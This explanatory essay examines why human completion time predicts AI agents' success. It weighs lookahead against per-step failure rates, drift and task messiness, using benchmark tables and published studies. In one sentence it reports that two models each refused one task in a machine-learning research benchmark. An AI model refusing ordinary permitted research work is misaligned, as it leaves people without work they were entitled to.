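|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
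| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

With the same coding agent and the same processor, o1 took 40 hours to get results that the best experts reached in about 2.8 hours. GPT-4 proposed the most experiments in the table but performed worst, so the number of experiments didn't make up for poor choices. Older models often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

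Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' processor time, but its final scores were only 14% higher. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets their average run against the best human attempt. However, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one task, so their figures cover only the other seven.

### What made the choices good

TasteVal shows that good choices save computing, but it doesn't show how long they take to make. The processor budget didn't run down while the researcher was thinking, so a decision that took a day used no more of the budget than one that took a minute.

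The experts worked for a median of 67 hours. None reached the 120-hour limit, so they must have used up their 40 hours of processor time, and the median expert worked for at least 27 hours while no experiment was using the processor. They spent some of that time choosing experiments and reading reports, and some waiting for the coding agent to write programs. They could also plan while experiments ran, so the share of time they spent choosing experiments is still unknown.

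Some of the experts' choices did involve looking ahead. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance between runs. Later, they ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Measuring the variation doesn't improve the score itself and is useful only for interpreting later results. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure it.

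Other good choices may have relied mostly on knowledge. Of the solutions that experts submitted, 72% combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe and 8% changed part of a method. None of 540 solutions submitted by models contained a newly invented component. Someone who already knows which methods tend to work together can recognise a good experiment without looking far ahead.

More thinking did help Opus 5.0, whose multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning effort and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried requiring the model to write 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. It then often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping a run early. Its multiplier rose by a further 38%, though that difference could be due to chance. The model also searched the literature much more widely, so the gain may not have come from looking further ahead.

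A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows. Predicting even the next experiment's result is therefore still difficult, which helps explain why so much research time goes to running experiments.

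TasteVal is also tidier than real research, because somebody had already chosen the problems and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the models' multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their previous values, though with so few tasks neither drop is statistically reliable. But separating the choosing from the coding doesn't seem to have distorted the results, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code.

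### Six runs in eight hours

After rejections, the best experts in TasteVal ran about 43 experiments each, averaging 56 minutes of processor time per experiment. At that pace, an eight-hour session might include six one-hour training runs. The other times in this example are invented.

| Activity | Minutes | Share of session |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task and writing the first training program | 40 | 8% |
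| Choosing what to run, six times | 30 | 6% |
| Changing the program, five times | 20 | 4% |
| Waiting for the six runs | 360 | 75% |
| Reading the results, six times | 30 | 6% |

Choosing experiments takes half an hour in total, but it determines what happens in the six hours of training. If the researcher picks the next experiment while the current one is running, choosing doesn't lengthen the session.

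Suppose the goal is the lowest possible loss, and the first run gets 3.50. A hasty researcher changes the training schedule for the second run, gets 3.47, and builds the other four runs on the new schedule. A more careful researcher repeats the first run, changing only the random starting values, and gets 3.46. When the new schedule gives 3.47 in the third run, this researcher knows the improvement could easily be chance and tries something else. The fourth run gets 3.30, which is clearly a real gain.

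Repeating the first run is the better option once the researcher considers how to interpret the third run, although judged on its own it is the worse option because it tests no new idea. If each run counts as a step, the choice has a decision depth of one. The choice took five minutes, and the hasty researcher's mistake affected four hours of computing.

A researcher with a compute multiplier of 2 relative to the hasty one would reach the same score after three runs instead of six, saving three hours of training, so longer thinking can be worthwhile. Ten more minutes of thought save time on average if the chance that they avoid a wasted one-hour run is above one in six.

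The session's length also depends heavily on the hardware. On a processor ten times as fast, the six runs would take 36 minutes, and the same researcher making the same choices would finish in two hours and 36 minutes. Under RE-Bench's rules, though, the researcher would keep working, fit in 22 runs and probably get a better score. The task's rating would still be eight hours.

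## If the hours are not mostly lookahead, why do they predict whether AI agents succeed?

Human completion time predicts agents' success well. Kwa and colleagues averaged all their models' success rates on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human time. The R² was about 0.8, meaning that length accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success between tasks. Anything that grows with a task's length could produce this correlation, including the number of chances to make a mistake, so it doesn't show that long tasks require planning far ahead.

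### The case for deeper search

One premise of the argument for lookahead is that reading and typing take up little of the time on METR's tasks. On this view, people spend most of the hours searching for a solution, working out where each option leads and revising their picture of the problem as they learn more. The number of possible sequences of steps grows exponentially with their length, so long tasks would need far more search than short ones, and an agent would fail when it can't keep that search on course.

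Lookahead would explain why an AI agent's chance of success depends on the logarithm of the time a task takes people. If someone has to check all ten options at each step, a task that takes ten times as long needs only one more step of lookahead. If each extra step lowers the agent's chance of success by about the same amount, that chance falls steadily with the logarithm of human time, roughly as Kwa and colleagues found.

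The assumption about how people spend their time is weak. They spend little of it typing but seem to spend a lot of it finding things out. They also leave most possible sequences unchecked, and in the gem puzzles, completion time poorly predicted how far ahead people had to plan.

Total time could predict success just as well even if lookahead took only a small share of it. Say reading always takes 60% of a task and lookahead 5%. A two-hour task then has 72 minutes of reading and six of lookahead, and an eight-hour task has four times as much of each. On a logarithmic scale, replacing each task's total time with a fixed percentage of it moves all the points by the same distance. This leaves R² unchanged, so reading time, lookahead time and total time would all predict success equally well.

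The actual share of time spent on each part of the work varies from task to task, but METR's original tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of more than 100,000. Over such a wide range, most parts of the work will take longer as the total time increases.

After Kwa and colleagues allowed for task length and each model's ability, the models' results were still correlated with one another, at 0.38 on average. Different models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, so some property of the tasks other than length must also affect difficulty.

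### Many steps, each with a chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation that needs no lookahead. Longer tasks have more steps, and a failure at any step could end the attempt. In the simplest version, an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard rate, for each minute the work would take a person.

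Let λ be the hazard rate and divide a task of length *t* into *n* equal pieces. The agent gets through each piece with a probability of about 1 − λ*t*/*n*, and it must get through all of them. As the pieces become smaller, its chance of finishing approaches

$$S(t) = \lim_{n \to \infty}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n = e^{-\lambda t}$$

At the 50% time horizon, *h*, this chance is one half. That makes λ equal to (ln 2)/*h*, so

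$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon therefore works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of getting through the first two hours of a four-hour task and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting through the rest, so its chance of finishing is 25%. Its chance of finishing an eight-hour task is about 6%.

Agents can succeed less often at longer tasks even when no step requires thinking about a later one. For example, a programmer might make 30 successive fixes, each following from the last error message. An agent with a 2.3% chance of failing at each fix would complete all 30 about half the time, and would complete 60 about a quarter of the time.

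Agents succeed less often as tasks require more steps. In *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using phone apps, GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks that needed at most five steps, 31% of those that needed six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) compared eight models on six families of tasks and found a decline in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and task family. But the paper cautions that this doesn't prove length causes failure, since longer tasks may also require more search or have stricter safety constraints.

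### Does the failure rate fall as a task goes on?

Under a constant hazard rate, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a quarter to a sixth, so the success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard rate would imply.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), withdrew the assumption of a constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. With *h* still the 50% horizon, we can write that curve as

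$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

This is Ord's original model when *k* is 1. When *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated *k* at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean for a two-hour horizon.

| Human completion time | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
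| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling rate might mean that agents face the main difficulties early. Those difficulties could be a few deep choices, which would fit an explanation based on lookahead, but they could also be as simple as finding the right file.

The curve compares different tasks, so it doesn't show what happens during a run. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of eight hours. Average success is then 55% on two-hour tasks and 38% on four-hour tasks. It falls by 45% over the first two hours but by only 29% over the next two, even though the hazard rate is constant within every task. The decline slows because the easier kind makes up a larger share of the successes as tasks get longer.

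*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how much tasks differ from one another. If an agent always passes some two-hour tasks and always fails others, the tasks must differ a lot. After allowing for these differences, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate, and some evidence of a rising one for leading models. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on.

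This estimate assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with a chain of small calculations. At each step, a model multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from a second list. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the same 24 opening steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when the chain had 48 steps.

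Every step in this task follows a fixed rule, so its decision depth is zero, yet making the task longer still caused more failures in the shared steps. A further experiment found that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the effect on Qwen3-8B. Longer lists explained about half of a larger effect on a second model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models are small and neither was working as an agent, so the effect may differ for leading agents on software tasks. Still, the experiment shows that length can make a task harder without requiring more lookahead.

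### Four other explanations

Experience with agents at METR suggests four other reasons why they might do worse on long tasks. The table adds Ord's explanation for comparison.

| Explanation | Why a longer task is harder | Does it involve lookahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps | There are more chances to fail | No |
| Vaguer goals | The agent must judge what a good result is | Sometimes |
| Specialised knowledge | The work needs skills that are hard to look up | No |
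| Drift | The agent's own past work and mistakes fill its context and make further mistakes more likely | No |
| Managing time and resources | The agent must divide a limited budget and decide when to change approach | Often |

Vague goals require lookahead when quality shows only in later work, as with code that somebody will have to maintain. Other vague goals, such as choosing the layout a customer will prefer, require judgement but may not require any thought about later steps.

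Specialised knowledge can make lookahead unnecessary. But such knowledge probably does little to explain why hours predict AI agents' success on METR's tasks, because current models already know a great deal about software and machine learning.

Drift comes from the length of the run. Developers probably train models mostly on shorter tasks, so a long record of a model's own work may be unlike anything in its training data. Managing resources comes closest to planning, because an agent with three hours of computing left has to consider what it would still have time to do after each experiment. But abandoning an approach that has already failed ten times mostly requires noticing the failures.

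The evidence on drift is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the hazard rate rises over long runs. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of agents on long web tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 kept doing useful work after 100 steps, and its results on hard tasks rose from 44.5% at 100 steps to 76.5% at 200.

One of its failures in *Odysseys* looks more like poor management. While planning a birthday weekend in New York, the agent used 140 of its 200 steps to compare hotel rates across every weekend in May, and it ran out of steps before writing the summary the user had asked for. Thinking ahead about the steps the summary would need might have prevented this, but so might a simple rule to write a draft early.

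### What else makes tasks hard?

To find sources of difficulty other than length, Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that make real work "messy", such as unclear scoring, a changing environment or no way to check an answer. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight. With length held fixed, each extra feature lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

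Four of the 16 features clearly reward looking ahead: a limited resource, a starting state that is hard to restore, a chance of irreversible mistakes, and an opponent who exploits weaknesses. Most of the others don't necessarily reward it. Kwa and colleagues combined all 16 into a single score, so we can't tell how much of the eight points comes from features that involve lookahead. They also chose features they expected to cause trouble for models, which probably makes the effect look larger. Messier tasks tended to be longer too, so when we predict success from length alone, some of length's apparent effect is due to messiness.

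The two tasks with a hidden function, where it helps to plan each probe, were among the hardest for their length, which is some evidence that lookahead matters. But Kwa and colleagues use these tasks as examples of agents struggling with unclear feedback. An agent may have planned its probes well and still been unable to tell whether its answer was right.

They also classified failed runs by two old models, GPT-4 1106 from 2023 and o1 from 2024. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools caused four of 31 failures by GPT-4 and six of 32 by o1. GPT-4 most often repeated actions that had already failed (12 runs), and o1 most often gave up or submitted an answer too early (16 runs). Some of those early submissions could also reflect poor planning, though many happened because o1 hadn't looked at all of the relevant code. o1 was also failing at harder tasks, so the difference doesn't show that it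 was worse at judging when to stop.

In a newer test, planning had a larger role. *PSE* (2026) divides an agent's use of tools into planning, selecting a tool and executing the action, and replaces Claude Opus with the weaker Claude Haiku in one part at a time. Overall success fell whichever part Haiku took over, and was most sensitive to planning.

"Planning" in that test means deciding whether to look for more tools, use one already found, or stop. These decisions may need little lookahead. Instructions about the field raised the agents' success rate from 29% to 55% for Opus and from 5% to 38% for Haiku, so Haiku with instructions did better than Opus without them. Much of what looked like weak planning may have been not knowing which operations the work required and in what order.

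### A weaker link in other kinds of work

METR (2026) reports that agents' time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research, partly because models had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. If long tasks were hard mainly because they required more lookahead, we might expect horizons to be similar across fields, at least where people do similar amounts of planning. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) also reports that 44% of computer tasks taking people less than 30 minutes were hard for agents, and attributes this to the demands of perception and interaction.

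Chess is an extreme case in the other direction. Epoch AI describes an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that chess programs of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days. Those programs could search many moves ahead in chess but could not have done a short software task. The conversion from chess strength to human time is speculative, but the example shows that a long horizon in a task full of lookahead does not necessarily carry over to other work.

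*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. In it, 41 language models answered written examples of 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers with experience in each occupation estimated how long the examples would take a person, and judged whether a manager would accept the models' answers without edits. The dataset has more than 60,000 of these judgements.

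Occupational tasks that took ten times as long had somewhat lower success rates. The log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data. If a task had a 60% success rate, one that took ten times as long would have a rate of 53% based on the occupational data and 34% based on METR's.

METR would consider the occupational link too weak for measuring time horizons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. The slope Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to a factor of about 1.08.

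The link also differed between occupations. It was strongest in personal care and service, and close to zero in legal work and among healthcare practitioners. In about half of the occupational groups, it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Mertens and colleagues considered whether METR's very short tasks explain the difference, but removing the shortest ones barely changed METR's slope, from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the occupational slope, but to explain the whole gap, the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. The researchers think the kind of task probably matters more.

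The task format may matter more than the occupation. In computer and mathematical jobs, the fall was still only 0.29, although the average example supposedly took a person about 20 hours. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and models answered in at most 700 words. Unlike METR's agents, they didn't have to find the right file, run code or recover from a failed test. Such work may be largely what makes a 20-hour task hard for an agent, and a written exercise removes most of it.

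Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may be steeper in some fields because longer tasks there have many more steps that depend on one another, so a serious mistake in any of them ruins the result. This explanation doesn't require anyone to look ahead, but their data don't test it directly.

### Changing the hours

Some of the time people spend on a task may not affect agents at all. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents often write code in one go where a person would build it up gradually, and they look up less. The minutes a person spends looking up a command count towards the task's length, but they don't make the task harder for an agent that already knows the command.

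Those minutes can still help predict whether an agent succeeds. In *OSWorld 2.0*, tasks that took people longer also tended to take agents more steps. A task that requires a person to look up many commands may also have many steps where an agent can fail.

Researchers have to change one part of the time and see whether agents' success changes to find out which part matters. Kwa and colleagues did this with a task that required finding a fact in a collection of research papers. They gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%.

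The original question mentioned the "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. When the question left out the name, the model searched more broadly. This change more than doubled human time by adding work that needed no lookahead, but it made the task easier for the agent.

This was only one task and one old model, so it is weak evidence about how often tasks that take people longer are easier for agents. A correlation as strong as the one METR found is compatible with many such cases. The correlation makes human completion time useful for predicting whether an agent will succeed, but it isn't evidence of which part of that time makes the task hard.
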